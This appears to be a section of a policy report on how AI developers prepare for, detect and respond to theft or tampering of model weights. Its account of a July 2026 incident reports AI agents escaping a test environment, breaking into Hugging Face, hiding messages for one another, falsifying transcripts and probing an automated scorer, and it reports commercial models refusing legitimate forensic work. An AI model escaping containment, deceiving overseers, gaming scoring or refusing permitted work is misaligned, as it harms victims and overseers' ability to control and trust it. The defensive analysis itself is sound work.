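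Industry guidance is more developed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) sets out roles, checklists and sample playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for one type of incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and someone has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime.

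### An inventory of every copy

The plan starts with a list of every copy of the weights. For each copy, the developer should record the model and date, the storage location, the format, the person responsible, and everyone who can read the file or obtain its decryption key. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for an inventory of models in production, but the list should also include unreleased models, which a thief may prefer. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend tracking which outside parties have full access to a model and where it runs for customers.

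The list of weight copies can be long. If a developer saves a checkpoint every twelve hours during a 90-day training run and keeps every one, it has 180 copies when training ends. Engineers then make compressed versions for cheaper inference and working copies for research.

A developer can keep the inventory by hand or have software scan its storage. A scan finds files that nobody recorded, but it can miss encrypted copies, offline disks and anything on a partner's machines. An inventory kept by hand can include all of these and explain why each copy exists, but it goes out of date when people are too busy to update it. Most developers probably need a daily scan and someone to investigate any files it finds that are missing from the inventory.

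The inventory should also list everyone who can give themselves access to the weights, along with those who already have it. Storage permissions might name twelve researchers, while forty administrators can grant themselves the same permission in a minute. If the inventory lists only the researchers, investigators who rely on it will have an incomplete list of people to check.

On the first morning of an incident, a developer without an inventory of its model weights may know which account the intruder used but not which copies that account could open. It must then assume that the intruder reached every model, which makes its warnings vague and its report to the government hard to use. Because the inventory would also help thieves find the weights, the developer should restrict access to it and keep a copy of it offline.

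### A signed record of file hashes

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer that records each checkpoint's hash when saving it can later compute the hash again to check whether the file has changed. On a machine that processes one gigabyte per second, checking a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes.

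An intruder who can change the weights may also be able to change the recorded hash. The developer therefore signs the record, using a secret key to compute a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for an altered record. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) covers signing in separate guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*.

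The main choice is where to keep the secret key used for signing checkpoints. If the training system holds it, software can sign every checkpoint automatically, but an intruder who controls that system can also sign false records. Having two employees keep the key on an offline device is much safer, but it is impractical for them to come in twice a day to use it. A reasonable compromise is to use an automatic key for ordinary checkpoints and an offline key for the models that customers will use. Each compressed version needs its own hash, because compression changes the hash, and a note of the file it came from.

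Without this record of signed hashes, a developer that suspects sabotage may find that two copies of the same model differ and be unable to tell which one was altered. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the developer signed it, so the check cannot detect tampering earlier in training or show whether anyone copied the file.

### Logs that an intruder cannot alter

Logs are automatic records of what people and programs did on a system. The Coalition for Secure AI's logging list focuses on prompts, outputs and the tools that AI agents use. Investigators of a weight theft depend more on records of who opened each weight file, who used the decryption keys, and how much data each machine sent out.

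An intruder with administrator rights can usually delete logs on the machines they control. The developer should therefore copy each log entry within seconds to write-once storage, which prevents changes and deletions until a set date. A different group of administrators should run that storage, with accounts that do not work on the main network.

The developer can run the log storage itself or pay an outside company to do so. An intruder who has taken over the developer's accounts has a harder time reaching logs held by an outside company, and a corrupt insider has less influence there. But the logs describe the developer's defenses in detail, so the outside company becomes another target.

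The developer also has to decide how long to keep logs. Storage costs money, and logs containing customers' prompts raise privacy problems, which is a good reason to store them separately from access records and delete them sooner. A short retention period is risky for access records because skilled intruders can stay hidden for years. If a developer keeps 90 days of logs and discovers an intruder who entered fourteen months ago, it has no record of the first eleven months of the intrusion. It cannot rule out that the weights were stolen during that time, so it has to plan as though they were.

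### Who may pull the plug

For each disruptive action, the developer should name a person with authority to take it, and a deputy, so that one of them is reachable at any hour. The three main disruptive actions are cutting network links, halting training and withdrawing a model from customers. If the night shift spends two hours trying to wake an executive, an intruder copying data at one gigabit per second will get 900 gigabytes, nearly half of a two-terabyte model.

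O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented incident. A model starts giving strange answers at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that a hack took place. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader checks the playbook and shuts the model down without asking them, which the leader can do only because someone senior agreed to it months earlier.

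O'Brien and colleagues describe ways to divide authority but do not recommend one. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and Amazon gave customer support staff a similar power over defective products. Sharing authority this widely makes a fast response more likely, but it also produces more false alarms, and an intruder with a stolen employee account could use the power to shut the company down. Concentrating authority in a few executives avoids those problems, but the response then depends on whether staff can reach them.

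Who can authorize an action should depend on how easily the developer can reverse it. Anyone on security duty should be able to cut a storage server's outgoing connection, since restoring it takes minutes. Halting training is more disruptive, because thousands of chips stand idle and the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If checkpoints are saved every twelve hours, the run loses at most twelve hours of training, and a senior engineer on duty could reasonably be trusted to make that decision. Withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it, so someone more senior should decide, but a person with that authority still needs to be available at any hour.

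Customers with safety-critical uses also need a substitute ready, such as an older model or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these arrangements and to relax uptime guarantees in emergencies, so that the developer feels less pressure to restore a dangerous model.

Software can also make the decision. O'Brien and colleagues consider automation appropriate where people would be too slow, and they give the exfiltration of weights, which is irreversible, as an example. A rule that automatically cuts a connection after an unusually large transfer works without a phone call, but it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. How often this happens depends largely on the alarm threshold the developer chooses.

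The plan should word roles so that the incident commander can act first and explain afterward. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, and the legal team is consulted. A cautious commander might read "consulted" as a requirement to reach a lawyer before acting, even in the middle of the night.

Instructions to preserve evidence and to contain an attack can also conflict in an emergency. The Coalition advises teams to make forensic copies, including copies of model weights, before containment. This is sensible for a compromised chatbot, but copying two terabytes at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes, and a thief may still be transferring the weights during that time. Cutting the network link and leaving the machine on is usually better, because it stops the transfer and preserves what is in memory.

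In-Q-Tel's list of topics for a response plan includes when to watch an intruder and when to interrupt. Watching can reveal who the intruder is and which other accounts he uses. A cautious rule for model weights would allow watching only while the team is sure that no weight files can leave its systems. A developer without such a rule will have to debate whether to interrupt during the incident, causing a long delay between the first alarm and the first action.

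### Communication off the compromised network

Responders should assume that the intruder can read their email and chat. This has happened at large technology companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. If the team writes that it will close the intruder's account at noon, the intruder can read this and try to finish copying the weights before then.

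One backup channel is a second messaging service, with separate accounts on devices that never connect to the company network. It supports group discussion and file transfer and keeps a record of decisions, but someone has to maintain the accounts and remove people who leave. A printed list of phone numbers is simpler and nearly impossible to hack, but calling thirty people is slow, and calls leave no written record unless someone takes notes. Each responder should probably have both, along with a printed copy of the plan, because the team may have to disconnect the server that stores it.

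The contact list should include people outside the company, such as the duty desk at each cloud provider, an outside forensic firm, and the government offices that receive reports. The team also needs a way to verify callers, and a code word agreed in person is enough. Without one, a stranger claiming to be the head of security could persuade an engineer to reopen a connection.

The tools for analyzing an attack need similar preparation. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the response team used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and this also kept the evidence away from outside providers. A frontier developer's own models may have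 safeguards that refuse the same material, and the model it would normally use may be under suspicion. The developer should therefore test a clean model on a separate machine before an incident.

### Contracts with cloud and inference partners

Developers often run their models on someone else's machines. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and computing providers write a shared playbook. For each type of incident, it would list what information each side holds, what each can shut down, when each must inform the other, and how the two will make decisions. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend requiring partners that hold a model's weights to comply when the developer decides to restrict the model.

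A weight-theft plan needs more specific promises from the partner. The partner should notify the developer of a suspected intrusion within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and preserve logs and disk images on request without waiting for a court order. It should also give the developer's investigators access and stop running the model when the developer tells it to. The contract should name a duty desk that can do these things at night.

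A partner will usually prefer a general promise to "cooperate reasonably". It is easy to sign and covers unforeseen events, but during an incident the partner's lawyers have to decide what it means, and they will think first about the partner's liability. Specific terms take longer to negotiate and may cost more. A large cloud provider may also refuse to hand over disk images that contain other customers' data. Renting dedicated machines avoids much of this problem but is more expensive.

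The developer could instead have the partner continuously copy the relevant logs to the developer's own write-once storage. This is safer because it does not depend on a request reaching the right person in time. Suppose an intruder copies weights from a partner's server on March 1, the partner deletes its network logs after 30 days, and the developer discovers the intrusion on May 15. Without the continuous copy, the partner would have deleted the evidence six weeks before the developer knew to ask for it.

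### Rehearsing a theft at the table

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one without touching real systems. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding one every quarter, with varied scenarios and staff from across the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's public commitment to run exercises for scenarios that include a security incident involving weights. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer is on record, so exercises are the closest most teams can get to real experience.

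An exercise on weight theft might take three hours and cover a day and a half of invented events. The incident commander, a security analyst, an infrastructure engineer, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive take part, ideally with someone from the cloud provider. At set times, a facilitator reads out new information from a script the participants haven't seen. An observer writes down each decision, who made it, when, and on what evidence.

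In the example below, an intruder starts copying a two-terabyte model at 01:30 on a Saturday over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the team doesn't stop him, he finishes shortly before 06:00.

| Time in the scenario | New information | Decision to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | A storage server has sent 300 gigabytes to an unknown address, and the transfer continues | Whether to cut the link, and who orders it | Nobody present has the authority, or the analyst waits for an executive |
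| Saturday 02:40 | The account belongs to an engineer on leave, who says she has not logged in | Which accounts to close, and where to continue the discussion | The team keeps planning in a chat that the account can read |
| Saturday 04:00 | The server held two checkpoints, and a cloud partner has a third copy | Which copies the account could reach | The team cannot list the copies or reach the partner |
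| Saturday 09:00 | The partner deletes logs after 30 days and asks for a legal basis to preserve the rest | Who sends the demand, and under which clause | No such clause exists, or nobody can find it |
| Saturday 14:00 | Other logs show that the intruder first used the account 41 days ago | Whether to report a theft, to whom and by when | Nobody recorded when the team first had good reason to suspect theft |
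| Sunday 10:00 | A journalist asks whether anyone has stolen the model | Who answers, and what the company knows | The company denies a theft that it cannot rule out |

The facilitator should penalize delay by adding another 225 gigabytes to the loss if nobody has cut the link by 02:40. The 14:00 entry creates a problem the team cannot solve, because the partner has already deleted the first eleven days of relevant logs. Good participants will say plainly what they can no longer know and treat the third copy as possibly stolen.

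The team fails the exercise if nobody can make a decision, if a decision rests on a fact that nobody checked, or if the plan contains an instruction that people cannot carry out. A reasonable decision that turns out badly does not count as a failure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), an untested proposal for overseeing AI developers, would also measure results such as the time taken to assess an alarm and the quality of disclosures. A company could use these measures to compare one exercise with the next, but a team that knows how it is scored may rush.

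Discussing a switch does not show that it works, so the Coalition for Secure AI also recommends technical drills in which staff test containment steps and measure response times. A developer could time how long it takes to cut the link to a server holding dummy files. It should also call the night contact without warning, because a weekday meeting cannot test whether anyone answers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Each failure needs someone responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a repeat test.

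### What AI playbooks still lack

The July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues describes current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Established procedures already cover ordinary data leaks and privacy breaches, but they largely do not cover model theft, attacks on model integrity, manipulated inputs, or incidents in which the model itself misbehaves. Responders lack clear methods for detecting these incidents, identifying who is responsible, and repairing the damage.

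The agenda calls for exercises that simulate model theft and compromised training, and for tools that detect altered models and restore them to safe checkpoints. It also calls for standard playbooks for developers, companies that deploy models, and regulators, which researchers would test before the industry adopts them widely. Gekker and colleagues list four conditions for success. Each company in the supply chain must know when to hand a problem to another, and someone must have clear authority to take disruptive steps. Incident response must also connect to the company's existing risk management, and companies need trusted channels for sharing what they learn.

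These findings are based on specialists' judgment, not on an inspection of developers' internal plans, which may be better than anything published. The public material supports the findings. The Coalition for Secure AI names model exfiltration as a suitable subject for a playbook, but none of its six sample playbooks deals specifically with the theft of weights. They cover poisoned data, manipulated prompts and memory, and stolen cloud credentials.

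The agenda partly shares this gap. Its examples of what an AI provider might do include retraining a model, isolating the servers that run it, revoking customers' access and returning to an earlier checkpoint. These all act on systems the developer still controls, so none would affect a stolen copy.

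## Detecting and confirming a compromise

A response cannot begin until someone notices a problem. After a covert theft of model weights, the developer's files and service look normal, so the first evidence is likely to be indirect, such as an odd login or a burst of network traffic. Most such signs have innocent explanations, and the team has to quickly identify the ones that do not.

### Warning signs

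| Threat | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A machine that can read weights sends out unusual amounts of data | A planned transfer to a cloud partner | Destination, total volume and the approval for the transfer |
| Theft | An unfamiliar account or program reads weight files | A new research job or backup | A call to the account's owner; logs of decryption key use |
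| Theft or sabotage | Someone uses credentials at an odd hour, from a new device or on new systems | Travel or night duty | A call to the owner; the account's other recent activity |
| Sabotage | A file's hash differs from the signed record | An engineer replaced the file and forgot to update the record | Comparison with an offline copy; logs of who wrote to the file |
| Sabotage | Weight files disappear or will not open | A failed disk or scheduled deletion | Storage logs and hardware checks |
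| Unauthorized disclosure | A copy, or a claim to have one, appears online | A hoax or a different model | Comparison with the developer's own weights |

No single sign reveals every way of stealing model weights. An employee who copies them onto a portable drive sends nothing over the network, so the record of file reads may be the only evidence.

A copy that appears online is the easiest sign to check. If its hash matches the signed record, the file is genuine. A compressed or slightly altered copy will have a different hash, so the developer has to compare the weights themselves. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, can also help. If the developer gave each partner a differently marked copy, the mark would show whose copy leaked. When an extortionist only claims to have the weights, the developer can ask for a few thousand of them. A match proves that the extortionist has at least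 part of the model.

### How long the weights take to leave

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the transfer rate. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. For the last column below, we assume that the developer has a 10% chance of noticing the transfer each day.

| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 TB | Amount gone after 30 minutes | Chance that the transfer finishes unnoticed |
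|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 180 GB | 99% |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 18 GB | 89% |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 1.8 GB | 29% |

At 100 MB/s, the person on duty has to be able to cut the connection alone, because a team that takes three hours to assemble will be too late. At 10 MB/s, a theft that starts at 18:00 on Friday finishes shortly before 22:00 on Saturday, so a developer with no weekend staff would not discover it until Monday. At 1 MB/s, a daily review by an analyst could be fast enough if monitoring detects a small, steady flow.

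These times are best cases for the defender. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that file size protects weights less than developers had assumed. The developer should therefore set its alarms and staffing for a much shorter transfer than the table lists.

An outbound limit of 1 MB/s is workable for a server that sends only text, since it allows roughly 200 answers of 750 words every second. The limit has to apply to the total leaving the site. If a developer instead caps each of 1,000 servers at 1 MB/s, an intruder who controls all of them can send out a terabyte in about 17 minutes. Images and video need more capacity, and so do planned transfers to partners, which the developer could allow through a separate route that requires approval from two people.

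A speed limit on outgoing data slows a theft, but an intruder who stays hidden for months can still finish it, so the developer also needs an alarm. An alarm on the total data sent to each destination helps because it does not depend on speed. If set at 50 GB, it would go off after about 14 hours at 1 MB/s, when 5% of the model had been taken.

### From alarm to confirmed incident

The analyst who receives an alarm should first check whether weights could be leaving at that moment. If the analyst cannot rule this out within minutes, the safest course is to cut the connection and continue investigating. The analyst should then call the account's owner at the number on the printed contact list, since an intruder may be answering the owner's messages. The team then uses the inventory to identify which copies of the weights the account could open.

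Confirming a theft means establishing that someone without permission could read the weights, that enough data left to contain a useful copy, and that this data was the weights. The evidence for each comes from a different record. Suppose an alarm at 03:00 shows that a researcher's account has read an entire one-terabyte checkpoint, and the researcher says she was asleep. The key server shows that the account obtained the decryption key, but network records show that only 40 GB left the site that night. The team has confirmed unauthorized access. A full copy probably did not leave over that connection, but the intruder may have moved one to another internal machine to send later, so the team has to search for one.

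The team should record this result as "unauthorized access confirmed, theft not ruled out". The evidence does not establish theft, but closing the case as a failed attempt could leave an attacker's copy of the weights undiscovered on an internal server.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best documented recent test of detection and investigation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems without human direction. They took credentials, source code and data related to OpenAI's test, but not frontier weights.

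Hugging Face was the first to recognize the intrusion. It says its monitoring uses language models to sort security alerts, and that it found the compromise by linking several alerts. Detection still took time, and the agents were active for almost 58 hours, from early on July 11, when they first obtained secrets from a production system, until the afternoon of July 13. An intruder sending weights at 10 MB/s for that long could have taken about two terabytes.

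*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian IT company noze, reports that several layers of Hugging Face's defenses had produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their severity soon enough. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already watch for the behavior involved, such as collecting credentials and moving between systems. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but both accounts suggest that the main difficulty was deciding which alerts mattered.

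OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its technical report of August 2026. On June 27, it received an alert about agents scanning its research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, fixed the flaw they had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet by another route just after midnight on July 8.

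The agents had also been leaving messages for one another in the software store since May. One internal team had seen some of this, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

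Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI's investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That realization came nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

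The response on July 19 was also slow compared with the transfer times above. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of more of OpenAI's machines. At 100 MB/s, an intruder could have copied a one-terabyte model twice in that time.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and no outsider appears to have tested it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents on OpenAI's premises for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

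### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). While stopping the intrusion, its team had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents used as a base. The team matched these with records from Hugging Face's systems. Much of the material was encoded, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team recovered after decoding the logs.

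Hugging Face says that the AI agents it used to analyze the log did in hours what would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. According to noze, Hugging Face's later report identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The refusals are understandable, since an attacker could easily pose as an investigator, but they delayed the team during an emergency. A developer could ask a provider in advance for permission to submit such material. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organization SANS, argues that such permission is no substitute for a self-hosted model tested in advance. Lee helped write the post-mortem that he summarizes.

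The evidence was also misleading in places. Lee writes that the agents left behind test code that Hugging Face's team could not tell apart from malicious software, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A team investigating a weight theft should therefore check important entries against a record that the intruder could not reach, such as network logs held by another company.

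Analysis done by AI needs similar checks. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to analyze, and they say they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. Before a developer tells the government that nobody opened a particular checkpoint, a person should check the original log.

The two investigations also reached different views of the motive. Hugging Face inferred from its evidence that the agents' aim was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the automated scorer worked. The victim of a theft can often establish what an intruder took well before it knows who did it or why, so a developer should not wait for those answers before issuing a warning.

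### Severity grades and false alarms

A severity grade tells staff how quickly to act on an alarm and whom to wake. OpenAI is developing a scale of this kind for its models' behavior, which will set out which events staff must escalate and what response each level requires. A simple scale for weights might look like this:

| Grade | What the team knows | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Something unusual happened, but nothing suggests access to weights | Repeated failed logins | Review within one working day and look for related alerts |
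| Medium | An intruder may be able to reach the weights | A storage administrator's account logs in from an unknown device | Analyst investigates within an hour, at any time of day |
| High | Someone has opened or changed weights without permission, and the team cannot rule out theft or sabotage | An unknown program reads a checkpoint | Incident commander joins at once; restrict access within 30 minutes |
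| Critical | Weights appear to be leaving, customers are using an altered model, or a copy is public | A large transfer continues to an unknown address | Person on duty acts immediately, then calls executives and lawyers |

The grade should depend on the worst outcome that the team cannot yet rule out. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June 27 activity to a test, but that did not show that the test was still contained. A second alarm about the same account or machine should also raise the grade. Lee notes that the early probing of Hugging Face produced weak signals, each below the level at which staff would escalate it.

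OpenAI's most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 100 MB/s, 180 GB of weights could still leave in that time, so an alarm about a large transfer should cut it off immediately.

A strict rule like this leads to more interruptions. Suppose a pause stops a training run for two hours on a cluster that costs $1 million a day. Each false alarm would cost about $83,000. If the developer puts the loss from a theft at $200 million, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 2,400 chance of preventing one. Cutting a single server's outgoing connection costs far less, so it makes sense on even weaker evidence.

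The staff time needed to review alarms is harder to justify. If programs read weight files 20,000 times a day and a rule wrongly flags 0.5% of those reads, analysts receive 100 false alarms daily. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work a day. With one real attempt a year, analysts would handle about 36,500 false alarms for each real one and would probably start closing alarms without looking closely.

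Requiring two signs together, such as an unusual read and an unusual transfer, sharply reduces the number of false alarms. If each sign had a false alarm rate of 0.5% and the two were unrelated, staff would see one false alarm every two days. In practice the rate would be higher, because a planned move to new storage produces both signs. The combined rule would miss an employee who copies files to a portable drive, so the developer should keep a log of single signs and review it later.

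Decoys can produce fewer and more reliable alarms. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. A developer could add a fake checkpoint with a tempting name and random contents. Backup programs might open it, but the developer can list them in advance, and any other access would justify alerting staff at any hour.

### When a developer "knows"

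Legal deadlines may run from the moment a developer discovers an incident or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so the team needs to recognize that moment. A legal commentary on the Hugging Face case published by Mondaq describes a comparable deadline in data protection law. Under European and British rules, an organization has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, even if the investigation is unfinished, and can supply missing details later.

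OpenAI's timeline shows how hard it can be to pick the date. If the internal software store had held frontier weights, the odd behavior revealed by the June 27 alert might not have supported a reasonable belief that anyone had reached them. By July 5, responders had evidence of unauthorized administrator access, and a regulator could fairly have argued that the period began that day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, but learning more about an incident later does not change the date on which the developer first knew of it.

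When the period starts can also depend on who in the company knew. A night analyst may have convincing evidence hours before any executive hears of it, and courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. A developer that starts counting only when its lawyers declare an incident therefore risks starting too late. A safer plan would start the period when the analyst or incident commander assigns a "high" grade, and would require that person to record the time and the evidence.

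This makes it tempting to grade incidents too low. A second person should therefore review any decision to downgrade an alarm about weights, and the team should keep the reasons on file, along with earlier versions of its findings. Both companies revised their public accounts of the Hugging Face incident, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections are valuable because they preserve what each company knew at the time.

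Reporting in stages suits investigations of a suspected compromise. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a thorough investigation of misbehaving agents could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower early inquiries could provide basic facts sooner.

If a deadline starts only when a developer knows enough about a compromise, a developer that does not read its alarms may never trigger it, and so could gain from being careless. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to assess every serious alarm about weights within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and to record the result.

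## Responding to theft and unauthorized disclosure

When a team has good evidence that someone is copying model weights, it first has to end the intruder's access. If a usable copy has already left, the team also has to limit the harm that copy can do. Most methods for ending access come from ordinary cybersecurity, but limiting the harm depends much more on police, hosting companies and the thief's possible victims.

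### The first hours

The team should cut the outgoing connection of the machine sending data, then those of every other machine holding the same weights, because intruders often have a second route. It should leave the machines switched on because their memory may contain the intruder's programs and sometimes the keys used to encrypt the stolen data. Investigators could use those keys to decrypt captured network traffic and determine exactly what was taken.

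Next, the team should revoke credentials, including those for staff accounts, the access tokens that programs use, the decryption keys for the weights, and any credentials held by partners. Changing a password often leaves existing sessions open, so the team has to end those too. It should issue new credentials from a clean machine, or the intruder may read them. Missing a single key can cause serious harm, as Cursor found after the Fireworks AI breach.

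Thieves often send data to a rented server and move it later, so a stolen copy of the weights may stay there for a few hours. The developer should call the hosting company, ask it to disconnect the server and preserve the disks, and involve the police if it refuses. The developer's staff should not break into the server to delete the copy. That would probably be illegal in the United States and many other countries, and it could destroy evidence. The developer also still wouldn't know whether the thief had made another copy.

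### What the intruder took

A statement that "the weights were stolen" covers several quite different situations, and the team needs to know which one it faces.

| What left | What the thief can probably do | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, readable weights | Run the model after some work on the software | Assume a total loss and start warning people |
| Complete weights with code for running and training the model | Run the model quickly and train it further | The same, with less time to warn |
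| Encrypted weights without the key | Nothing yet, but he may return for the key | Destroy the old key after re-encrypting the developer's own copies |
| Part of the weights | Possibly nothing, possibly repair the gap | Find out which parts left and protect the rest |
| Code or design documents only | Prepare a better second attempt | Expect another attack on the weights |

Encryption offers the only good chance of disabling a stolen copy. If the thief took an encrypted file without the key, the developer has to re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, check that they open, and then destroy the old key everywhere, including in backups. Changing keys is not enough, because the old key still opens the stolen file. Once the old key is destroyed, the thief can read the file only by breaking the encryption. But a server has to hold decrypted weights in memory to run the model, so an intruder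 who controlled the server may have taken readable weights without ever requesting the key.

A partial copy is harder to judge. A language model passes its input through a long series of layers, so a gap in the middle usually ruins the output. But researchers have made working models out of incomplete ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on recognizing copied models, includes tests on Sheared-Llama, a model made by cutting parts out of Meta's Llama 2 and training the rest further. A thief with 90% of a model and plenty of computing power might do something similar, while one with 10% probably has little of use. It is unclear how much of a frontier model a thief would need.

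The developer should record which files an intruder copied and in what order. Suppose a model is stored as 60 files and the team cuts the intruder's connection after 46 have been copied. If the team can identify those 46 from its logs, it knows which 14 the intruder still needs and can watch every remaining copy of them.

### Cutting the intruder off or watching

An intruder who is cut off learns that the developer has found him. If he has other accounts, he may erase logs, wait a month and come back. Watching him first can reveal those accounts, so the team can close them all at once. OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows the danger of closing only the known route, since the agents soon found another.

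If a team watches an intruder for another hour before cutting off access, it will usually lose only a little more data. When the intruder is copying model weights, the last hour may do the most damage, because it turns an unusable partial copy into a working one. Suppose the intruder has 60% of a model and will finish in three hours, while the team thinks it needs four hours to find the intruder's other accounts. If the team watches for that long, the intruder will get the whole model.

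The team may be able to keep watching an intruder while stopping the weights from leaving. Engineers could slow the transfer sharply, which looks like a network fault, or replace the files the intruder has not yet read with random numbers of the same size. The replacement could take longer to notice, since the intruder may not discover it until they try to run the model. Both methods need preparation, and a team that has never rehearsed them should cut the connection. Watching is also riskier when the intruder is a group of AI agents, which can read hundreds of secrets before the team can meet.

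Once an intruder has taken a complete copy of a model's weights, cutting the connection can no longer prevent that theft. Leaving the intruder connected and monitoring them then becomes easier to justify, provided they cannot reach newer models or customer data, and investigators may ask for it. The developer should agree on when the monitoring will end and who can stop it early.

### After a complete copy is gone

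The developer's earlier safety tests may have measured the model with its safeguards in place. A thief can train away the model's refusals and won't have the filters that screen questions and answers, which run on the developer's servers. The developer should therefore remove the refusals from its own copy, on an isolated machine, and repeat its tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, whose weights it published in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI trained versions for harmful use and reported that they did not reach its high-capability thresholds. A developer that runs these tests before any theft can start warning people days sooner.

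The results mean little unless they are compared with the risk from models and other technologies that people already have. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk that releasing a model adds to this baseline as "marginal risk". They estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best openly available ones on prominent benchmarks. If so, a stolen two-year-old model may add almost no risk, while a stolen unreleased model gives the thief an advantage that shrinks over the following months.

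Stolen weights also make the developer's own service easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed models. A thief could likewise test prompts on the stolen copy until one gets past its refusals, then try that prompt on the public service, where it may work the first time. The developer should search for such prompts itself and strengthen its filters.

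Whom to warn depends on what the tests show. If the model can design dangerous biological sequences, companies that make DNA to order need to tighten their screening. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer should contact software makers and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids. It could also give them the model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding such flaws, to selected organizations so that they could use it for defense. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla used it to find and fix more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. After a theft, if a software maker fixes a flaw before the thief exploits it, the thief can't use it against people who install the update.

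A public announcement reaches more people, but it also alerts criminals that a copy exists and may be for sale. Usually the developer should first tell the government and the organizations most exposed, then announce the theft once there is something the public can do. It should not wait long, because the news will get out anyway once, say, fifty hospitals know.

Police can obtain orders against hosting companies, seize servers and arrest people. Intelligence agencies may recognize the intruder's methods from earlier attacks. As Gekker and colleagues point out, governments have classified threat intelligence and counterintelligence skills that AI companies lack. But an agency may want the developer to stay silent while it investigates, and the developer may need to warn people. The agency and the developer should agree on how long any silence will last and what would end it early.

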